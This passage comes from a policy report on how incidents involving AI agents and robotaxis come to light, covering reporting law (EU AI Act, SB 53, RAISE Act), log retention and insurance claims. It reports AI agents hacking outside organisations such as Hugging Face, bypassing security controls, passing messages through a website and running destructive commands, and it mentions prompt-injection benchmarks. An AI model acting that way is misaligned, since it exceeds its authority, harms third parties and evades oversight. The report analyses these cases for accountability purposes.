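| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Robotaxis usually appear in public records because they crashed, whereas AI agents often appear because a researcher found a way to make them misbehave. In responsible disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw so that the company can fix it before anyone exploits it, so actual harm is rare in these cases.

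Of the registry's 336 generative-agent records, 242 came from responsible disclosure or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved realized harm. Of the other 94, 78 (83%) involved realized harm. Most of the gap between agents and physical systems in the share of records with realized harm therefore comes from how the events became public.

The 83% doesn't measure risk either. Companies seldom report an agent's mistake if a safeguard stopped it, and they can't report one that nobody noticed. The registry also counts a campaign as one record, however many victims it had. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts can show how often agents fail or which company's agents are most dangerous.

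A few prolific publishers can change the percentages considerably. One independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The same problem distorts comparisons between types of agent. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but most of the assistant records are researchers' findings, while more than half of the autonomous-system records are attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalog so that each type of agent had the same mix of disclosure routes, the figures were 42% and 45%. Some of the groups used in this adjustment are tiny, so it can't rule out a real effect of autonomy.

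The researchers work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could affect which events they collected and how they labeled them. One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so the review was not independent. The researchers have prepared their data and code for others to audit.

The catalog is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests than for estimating risk. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases, all of which involve an attacker hiding instructions in something the agent reads. A developer who relied on that benchmark alone would never test for failures like those in the catalog's 92 records that involve no attacker, such as an agent running a destructive command on its own.

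### What an investigator would need

Even a catalog designed for agent incidents lacks details that its sources omit. The agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 of them it is unclear from the sources whether any safeguard worked.

Ezell and colleagues set out what someone would need to find the cause of an agent incident. They look for causes in the system itself, such as its training or its standing instructions, in the context, such as a malicious web page or an unclear request, and in errors the agent made while observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Because much of the evidence is sensitive, they distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it:

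| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Every input and output of the model and other components, with times and identifiers |
| System details | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and non-sensitive settings | Training and design documents, and a log of changes to each version |
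| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, and any errors |

In the earlier example of the missing refund, the activity log would show that the agent called the wrong tool, and the documentation might show that the right tool had a confusingly similar name. If the mistake started after an update, the change log would help investigators see that. A news story about a customer who never got a $686 refund would probably contain none of this.

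Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the Copilot email flaw from public information. They could tell that Copilot had failed to filter out the malicious instructions, but not whether it had mistaken them for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but outsiders would need logs and change records to judge whether the fix is adequate.

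Logs are also useless if the company deletes them before anyone looks. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers could arrange for Anthropic to store nothing. Under the default, an accountant who found a ledger error after ten months would have had no logs to check unless their own company had kept a copy.

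The researchers suggest that companies keep full logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. This doesn't help with silent failures, because nobody knows there is anything to investigate until the logs are gone. The researchers also suggest keeping logs for longer whenever agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. This works better for silent failures because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting an incident.

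### What 22 incident reports left out

Organizations that have the logs of an incident don't necessarily publish the basic facts about it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined reports of 22 incidents in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, the limits their operators had set. Each incident had a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a government body.

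Nine of the 22 reports don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within those limits. Five don't record whether the agent stopped or asked for help, and only one records whether it had any way to stop.

In that report, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command didn't work because of a configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times. Without these details, a reader would reasonably conclude that the agent had refused to stop and that its training needed to change, when a working stop command might have prevented the harm.

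Public reports of agent incidents tend to describe the attempt that succeeded. They leave out how many times the agent had already tried and how many of those attempts safeguards blocked, so readers can't tell whether the agent was unusually persistent or the safeguards were unusually weak.

The figure of nine is approximate. A second reader independently assessed whether each task was feasible and agreed with the first on only 55% of the incidents, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". Nearly all the incidents happened during testing or training, and only one involved an agent in ordinary use, so the audit provides little evidence of how well businesses document their own agents' mistakes.

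Bouke recommends that every incident report give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. Most reports on incidents during evaluations lack a detection date. In one case where all three dates are known, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on August 11, and the public disclosure came 44 days after that, on September 24.

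Under the AIID's guide, editors date an incident by when it happened, if they can, but the standard fields don't include the date of detection. An editor can explain a long gap between the two dates in an optional note. Even if all 1,460 incidents had reliable event dates, a researcher would have to work out from the original articles how long each one had gone unnoticed.

Public reports could include how long a failure went unnoticed and who or what discovered it, both of which Wu tracked in a single personal-assistant system. The source of discovery could be recorded simply as "automated alert", "employee", "customer" or "outsider". With enough reports, researchers could see which kinds of failure stay hidden longest and which kinds of check tend to find them. But the start date would sometimes be a guess. If an agent has updated a ledger every night for months, the company may need the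 old logs to find out which night it first went wrong.

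## Legal duties to report harm from AI agents

A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps, because a company that has to file a report must at least write down what happened and when. In December 2026, four sets of rules come closest to covering harm from AI agents:

| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | National market surveillance authorities or the EU's AI Office |
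| EU code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, if they have signed it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
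| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The reporting duty that looks broadest, Article 73 of the EU AI Act, applies only to high-risk systems on the EU market, according to the European Commission's official copy of the amended text (*Article 73*). These include certain systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that does a company's bookkeeping would not normally be covered.

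The duty probably doesn't bind anyone yet either. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for most high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so its start date did not move. But the delayed sections contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, and until that test applies, there are no high-risk systems to report on.

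Most agents run on general-purpose models, and Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines for these reports. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

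SB 53 has a much higher threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes, meaning that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
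3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke this don't count.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. A report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the report to include when the incident was discovered or who discovered it.

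New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The main difference for incident reporting is New York's shorter deadline.

### Reports filed so far

OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. It did not report two other episodes, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. In the other, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. Independent security researchers disclosed that episode in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

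A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a paper on the wording adopted in 2024, had already noted that the threshold is hard to assess consistently.

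It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models a company is still testing. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases raise this question. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be.

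California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by September 30 the company had sent notices about its models' misaligned activity to 100 outside organizations. Some notices concerned models that had bypassed security controls, and others concerned websites or services that the models might have disrupted. OpenAI evidently knew of many more incidents than it is known to have reported to regulators.

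Outsiders can't tell whether any company has filed a report under SB 53. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even legislators may receive them with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymized summary in 2027.

### What starts the clock

These deadlines depend on when an organization identifies an incident, not on when the harm occurs. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organization using the system) becomes aware of the incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred.

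Under the EU code, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that never becomes aware has no deadline. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents only on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25.

NHTSA's rule that an unverified allegation counts as notice would avoid some of this delay, but only if somebody made an allegation.

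A slow, diffuse harm can fail to trigger any of these reporting deadlines if nobody notices it, or if people notice only parts of it. If 50 customers each query a 40-cent charge, 50 employees may each refund one without learning about the others. Nobody at the company is then aware of a serious incident, even though it has received 50 complaints.

A company may also know about the whole loss but not that an agent caused it, and may blame an employee or another supplier's software update. The agent's developer knows even less, because it doesn't have the customer's ledger and may have deleted its own logs.

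It is also hard to tell when errors slowly accumulating in a ledger become a serious incident, because no single wrong entry makes them one. SB 53 requires catastrophic damage to arise from "a single incident", so it is unclear whether a year of separate small errors could count together.

### Three cases

Suppose an agent adds small errors to a company's ledger for six months before an accountant finds them at the year-end audit. Article 73 doesn't apply because bookkeeping is not a high-risk use. The errors are unlikely to count as serious harm to property under the EU code, and they are far below the thresholds in California and New York. No AI law requires a report, even after the accountant has worked out exactly what happened.

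Financial reporting law works better if the company is listed on a US stock exchange. If its board concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts, the company must disclose this within four business days under Item 4.02 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K. This deadline also depends on someone finding the error, but an auditor must check a listed company's accounts every year. The company can correct smaller errors without an announcement, and a small private firm may not be audited at all.

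In the second case, an agent copies a password into a file that anyone can read. A year later, a thief finds the password and uses it to download customer records. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply unless the theft leads to a catastrophe. The EU code might apply, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches to which a model contributed indirectly. But the developer would have to learn that its model had leaked the password before it could report the breach, and even the victim may not know that.

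Data protection law is much more likely to produce a report. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organization doesn't need to know how the thief got the password. But it also doesn't have to report whether an AI agent was involved, so the authorities could receive hundreds of notices about passwords that agents had leaked and never see the pattern.

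The third case is the billing agent that overcharges 100,000 customers by 40 cents each, for a total of $40,000. It would have to overcharge more than 2.5 billion people by that amount to pass SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in damage. The harm would also count only if the agent had evaded control or done something that would be a crime, such as theft, if a human did it, and an accidental billing error isn't theft.

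The number of victims could matter more under Article 73. Pricing health insurance for individuals is a high-risk use, though ordinary billing isn't. From December 2027, if an agent overcharged for health insurance in several EU countries in breach of EU law, this might count as a widespread infringement, which a provider must report within two days of becoming aware.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further in adding up small events. It requires banks and other financial companies to treat repeated computer incidents as one major incident if the incidents share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and are serious enough when taken together. A billing error might not qualify as a computer incident under the act, but an AI law could count incidents the same way.

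### The choices behind a reporting system

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, and examine nine existing systems in safety-critical industries. Applied to SB 53, their framework helps explain why the law has so little to do with damaged ledgers:

| Dimension | SB 53 | A system for ordinary agent errors |
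|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Warn the state about catastrophic risks | Learn which mistakes agents make and how to prevent them |
| Who submits and receives reports | Model developers and members of the public report to an emergency agency | Businesses that use agents report to a body with software expertise |
| Type of incident | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Wrong, missing or unauthorized changes to records and accounts |
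| How far the risk has materialized | Mostly actual harm | Also errors that someone caught before they cost anything |
| Enforcement | Mandatory for developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large ones | Mandatory above a total loss per fault, voluntary below it |
| Anonymity | The annual summary is anonymized | The business stays anonymous but the agent's version is public |
| What happens after a report | The agency reviews it and may pass it to other officials | Other users of the same version get a warning |

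The choices in SB 53 fit its goal. An emergency agency doesn't need reports of missing invoices, and a developer couldn't report most of them anyway. The second column would suit a different law that placed the duty to report on the businesses that hold the records.

Members of the public can report confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the state has to review only developers' reports. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that outside evaluators don't get the same protection.

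That list of protected recipients also excludes outside evaluators. Duball reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with evaluators. One had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies.

Article 73 requires more than SB 53 after an incident is reported. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures. SB 53 has no comparable duty to investigate a reported incident.

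### Arguments over broader duties

In 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. The case for broader duties is that authorities would hear about problems earlier and have fuller data. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticizes SB 53 for not requiring developers to report the details of a specific danger until it has caused harm. That is broadly right, although the law requires them to report some dangerous deception before anyone is hurt.

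OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but now wants it to cover models during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has proposed including conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but not the ledger or the overcharges.

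The main practical objection is that regulators would receive too many reports to sort through. If a million businesses each reported one agent error a month, regulators would receive 12 million reports a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 1,000 full-time employees. NHTSA, by comparison, expects fewer than 10,000 crash reports a year. Requiring one report per fault, however many records it affected, would reduce the number considerably. According to Ziosi, one of the choices California has to make early on is how to triage incident information.

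Latham & Watkins describe draft Commission guidance that tries to limit the paperwork created by overlapping reporting duties. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, companies would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights. This spares them from reporting twice, but records of agent failures could end up scattered across many authorities.

Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. A state can investigate even when public records law keeps a report secret, and by early October California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the security of its models. The investigation followed a serious break-in and might well have happened without OpenAI's disclosure. But another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to volunteer information.

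More worryingly, companies may avoid looking for errors. If the reporting period starts when a company discovers harm, a company that never compares its agents' work with independent records will have fewer deadlines to meet than one that does. Broader definitions of harm would make this worse, because every additional check could uncover something reportable.

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US health privacy law, an organization's deadline for reporting a breach runs from the first day it knew about the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for agents would stop a company from extending its deadline by ignoring its own records. Regulators would still have to define reasonable diligence, for example by deciding whether a business should reconcile an agent's ledger every month or check a sample of its work every day.

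## Insurance claims as a source of incident data

Reporting laws depend on companies telling the authorities what they know. Insurance claims usually come from injured people or the owners of damaged property, who can file them without the company's cooperation.

If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car, the car's owner can claim against the robotaxi company's liability insurance, which covers harm to other people, or on their own policy. If they use their own policy, their insurer can then try to recover the money from the robotaxi company's insurer. An insurer's adjuster looks at the damage, decides who was at fault and estimates the cost. The claim file records when the crash happened, when the claim arrived and, eventually, what the insurer paid.

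The owner has a financial reason to come forward even if the robotaxi company keeps quiet, so the record no longer depends on one company's account. For example, the woman whom Cruise's car dragged could seek compensation regardless of what Cruise told NHTSA. Claimants also have a financial reason to exaggerate, and insurers have one to dispute claims. An adjuster may still need the operator's video to decide who was at fault.

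Claims can reveal small collisions that NHTSA's order exempts from reporting, and injuries that a person notices only days after a crash. They also put a dollar value on the harm. Crash reports include crashes that were someone else's fault or damaged only the robotaxi, which rarely lead to a liability claim against the operator. Neither source normally includes near misses. Crash reports arrive sooner and are partly public, while insurers keep their files private.

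### Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles

Researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. They counted liability claims for property damage and bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. In its announcement, Waymo (2024) describes these claims as a proxy for collisions in which the driver was at fault. The human baseline came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

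| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |

The intervals here use the exact Poisson formula, a standard way to allow for chance in small counts, and don't account for uncertainty in the human figures. One more injury claim would have lowered the second reduction from 92% to 88%.

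The researchers also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars that have driver assistance. The reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so better equipment explains little of the gap. The same team's earlier study of 3.8 million miles adjusted its human baseline by zip code because some areas produce more claims than others.

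The intervals don't account for bias. Waymo helped write a study of its own product, and the baseline comes from Swiss Re's private data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation. Still, a bias would have to be very large to explain the gap between 9 claims and 78.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a later study without Waymo's involvement, also found a reduction, with Waymo's cars involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to police. Over roughly 50 million miles, the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The claims study found a larger reduction, but the results are compatible because the two studies count different events. A robotaxi that is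 rear-ended while waiting has been in a crash, but its operator probably won't face a liability claim.

Insurers want more data than this before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, wants credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, how large the losses are, what causes them and what repairs cost. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the rates in the claims study, that distance would produce about 71 property claims and 16 injury claims, enough for a much firmer estimate.

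### Claims that have not arrived yet

Some people file a claim months or years after a crash, perhaps because an injury turned out to be worse than they first thought. The insurer is therefore liable for claims it doesn't yet know about. Actuaries, who calculate insurers' risks, call these claims "incurred but not reported" and estimate their number from how long past claims took to arrive.

The table shows the claims against an imaginary robotaxi company as of the end of 2025. For simplicity, nobody claims later than the second year after the year of the crash. The figures in italics are estimates.

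| Year of crash | Miles driven | Claims by the end of that year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 million | 40 | 60 | 66 |
| 2024 | 30 million | 60 | 90 | *99* |
| 2025 | 40 million | 80 | *120* | *132* |

For crashes in 2023 and 2024 together, the company had received 100 claims by the end of the crash year and 150 a year later, a growth factor of 1.5. Over the following year, the total for 2023 grew from 60 to 66, a factor of 1.1. Using the chain-ladder method, the actuary multiplies the 90 claims for 2024 by 1.1 to get 99. Claims for 2025 still have both years of growth ahead, so the estimate is 80 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 132. The company has received 236 claims across the three years and should expect about 61 more.

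Once the actuary adds the late claims, the company's rate is 3.3 claims per million miles in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If only the claims received so far were counted, the rates would be 3.3, 3.0 and 2.0, and the company would seem to have become much safer.

A fast-growing fleet is especially likely to create this illusion, because so many of its miles are recent. Waymo's fleet was growing fast, and the second claims study covered more than six times the distance of the first. But it would take a great many late claims to change the conclusion. If they tripled the number of injury claims from two to six, the reduction would still be 77%.

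### Why the method fails for agents

The chain-ladder method assumes that future claims will arrive about as late as past ones did. Robotaxi companies change their software often, but a new version has little effect on how long an injured cyclist takes to call a lawyer. With an AI agent, the delay depends on how somebody finds the error, which can change whenever a company adds or removes a check.

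Suppose an agent makes 60 costly errors a year. Companies file claims for 20 of them within the year and for the rest later, so the actuary multiplies the first year's claims by three to estimate the total. The companies then start to reconcile their ledgers every month and file 40 claims in the first year. The actuary now expects 120, twice the true number. If the companies had instead relaxed their checks and filed only five claims in the first year, the estimate would have been 15, a quarter of the true number.

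Insurers have no record of how long claims take to arrive for a new kind of agent. Eight claims in its first year could mean a total of 16 if half of all claims arrive by then, or 160 if only one in 20 does. If no claims have arrived, multiplying the count gives an estimate of zero, whatever the multiplier. Actuaries can avoid this by starting with an expected claim rate and adjusting it as claims come in, but they need some basis for that rate.

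*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that claims histories will have limited use for agents even once they exist. The length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, while valuable claims data can take a year or more to influence prices and safety standards. The paper recommends estimating failure rates by testing each system under the conditions it will work in. Such tests could supply the expected rate that actuaries lack, but they can't show how long an error will stay hidden in somebody's accounts.

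### How an agent's error ends without a claim

Even a perfect estimate of late claims would leave out errors that never lead to a claim. A customer who forgets about a missing $686 refund doesn't file one, and neither does a company that hasn't noticed a gap in its ledger.

Small losses often fall below the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder must pay. Suppose a company's AI agent pays 1,000 invoices of $40 each twice, the company can't recover the money, and its policy has a $10,000 deductible for each loss. If the duplicate payments count as a single loss of $40,000, the insurer pays $30,000. If they count as 1,000 separate losses, the insurer pays nothing, and the company has little reason to file a claim.

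Insurance policies have clauses for combining related losses, but insurers and customers often disagree about what the clauses mean. After September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that traditional tests, such as whether losses happened close together in time and place, work poorly for digital harms. It suggests that policies specify whether, for example, similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

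Other losses lead to claims that nobody connects to an AI agent. If a thief uses a password that an agent leaked, the insurer may record only a data breach.

Insurance claims become a less reliable record of agent failures when policies exclude losses caused by AI. A company that knows about the exclusion may not bother to claim, or may blame the error on the employee who approved the agent's work. The insurer's files would then show fewer agent failures than before, even if agents were causing more of them.

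### When late discoveries are covered

Policies also differ in how they treat harm that people discover late. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, even if the claim comes years later. A claims-made policy covers claims made while it is in force, usually for errors after an agreed start date. In the United States, general liability policies are usually occurrence policies, while professional and cyber liability policies are usually claims-made.

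Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent makes an error in a client's tax return in March 2026, and the client finds it in February 2027. With an occurrence policy, the 2026 insurer pays, but with claims-made policies, the claim falls under the 2027 policy. If the insurer added an AI exclusion when the firm renewed in January 2027, the firm has no cover, even though it was insured when the agent made the error. Many policies would have let the firm keep its cover by reporting the error before the renewal, but the firm didn't know about it.

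Claims-made policies leave insurers less to estimate because few claims can arrive after the policy ends. But their records don't reliably show when failures happened. A rise in claims in 2027 could come from mistakes by agents that companies stopped using in 2025. Claims that arrive after a company has closed or dropped its insurance may not appear in any insurer's figures.

### Exclusions and agent policies in 2025 and 2026

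Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI losses they had never priced. This "silent" coverage, as insurers call it, accounted for more than 90% of their exposure to agent risk as of March 2026, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims by customers and the public. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A narrower form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel (ISO, 2025, *Exclusion*).

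The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* notes that Verisk, ISO's parent company, based this on definitions from government sources and US insurance regulators. The definition clearly includes agents that run on language models. The scope of "arising out of" is less clear. If an engineer designs a faulty ladder after asking a chatbot for advice, the insurer and its customer could easily disagree about whether the resulting injury arose out of AI.

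Several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed exclusions of their own, and US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one insurance lawyer has seen a growing number of filings to use ISO's forms. A filing shows that an insurer wants the option of excluding AI, but it doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach.

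These exclusions matter little in the case of the damaged ledger, because general liability insurance doesn't normally pay to correct a company's own records. Other policies are more relevant. The law firm Fenwick explains that cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI. It also says that technology errors and omissions policies, which cover suppliers of software and similar services, could cover liability for software errors.

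Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding AI from coverage, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss without one. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose customers' data without any outside attacker being involved. An agent's bookkeeping error, such as leaving a payment out of a ledger, is even further from the events these policies describe.

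Some insurers now sell policies written for AI. Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL among those that cover risks such as false output or a model that performs worse than expected. Stand-alone policies cover up to $50 million, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the available products as expensive, often narrow and in short supply. It also advises insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model, because a fault at one developer could affect thousands of customers at once. An adjuster would then have to work out whether an error came from the model or from the customer's setup, which is often impossible without good logs.

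Insurers still have very little claims data on agents. Claims Journal reports that the shortage makes the risk hard to price, and the insurers it names give no counts of agent claims. Lawsuits provide a rough public indicator. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. But these suits are unproven allegations, and the total covers AI in general. The same paper recommends that regulators collect the number of AI policies, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims, as US regulators already do for cyber insurance. Those figures would show how much insurers pay for AI losses, but they wouldn't record what the agents did wrong.

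### Could insurers monitor agents?

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers audit their customers' agents, repeat technical tests every few months and offer lower premiums for better safeguards. Later, insurers could get data from model developers on how often a customer's agent sends payments or changes other systems, and how often the developer blocks its requests. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

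Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October 2026, aims to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). To price such cover, an insurer has to connect what an agent does with what its mistakes cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to do this using records of agents' behavior, together with where the agents work and what their customers stand to lose.

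American anesthesiologists provide an encouraging precedent. In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, they and their insurers began pooling malpractice claims to find out what went wrong and develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted the practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that experts widely consider the project a major cause. But when a patient dies under anesthesia, the hospital knows at once and the family has good reason to ask questions, so these deaths led to claims that insurers could study.

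Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the best quarter of cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market average. This is weak evidence that they prevent losses, because ranking insurers by that share guarantees a gap between the best and the rest. The gap between the top and bottom quarters widened during a surge of ransomware in 2020, which is somewhat stronger evidence. In a German survey, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the whole economy, but businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

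Scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security. Cyber policies cover only 1–10% of cyber losses, and major insurers didn't set up a partnership to share data until 2021, partly because each hoped to profit from knowing more than its rivals. There is also evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers conceal information that could be used against them in court. An insurer can therefore learn a good deal from an incident without anyone else learning from it.

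Insurers have little reason to look for losses they won't have to pay. A company whose AI billing agent overcharges each customer by 40 cents gains from the error, and its insurer loses nothing unless the customers sue. An insurer that excludes AI-related losses from its coverage has no financial reason to monitor a client's agents.

Insurers are more likely to monitor an AI agent if its errors could lead to a large claim that the policy clearly covers. Some of that monitoring could also catch smaller mistakes. For example, an insurer that covered bookkeeping errors could require clients to reconcile their ledgers with the bank every month. But if a client then found a missing payment smaller than the deductible, the insurer would learn about it only if the policy required the client to report such errors.

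## What can be inferred when harms are found late or never

Crash reports, news databases and insurance claims include only the harms that somebody has found. A small model shows how much the count depends on how likely people are to find a harm and how long that takes.

### Counting known harms

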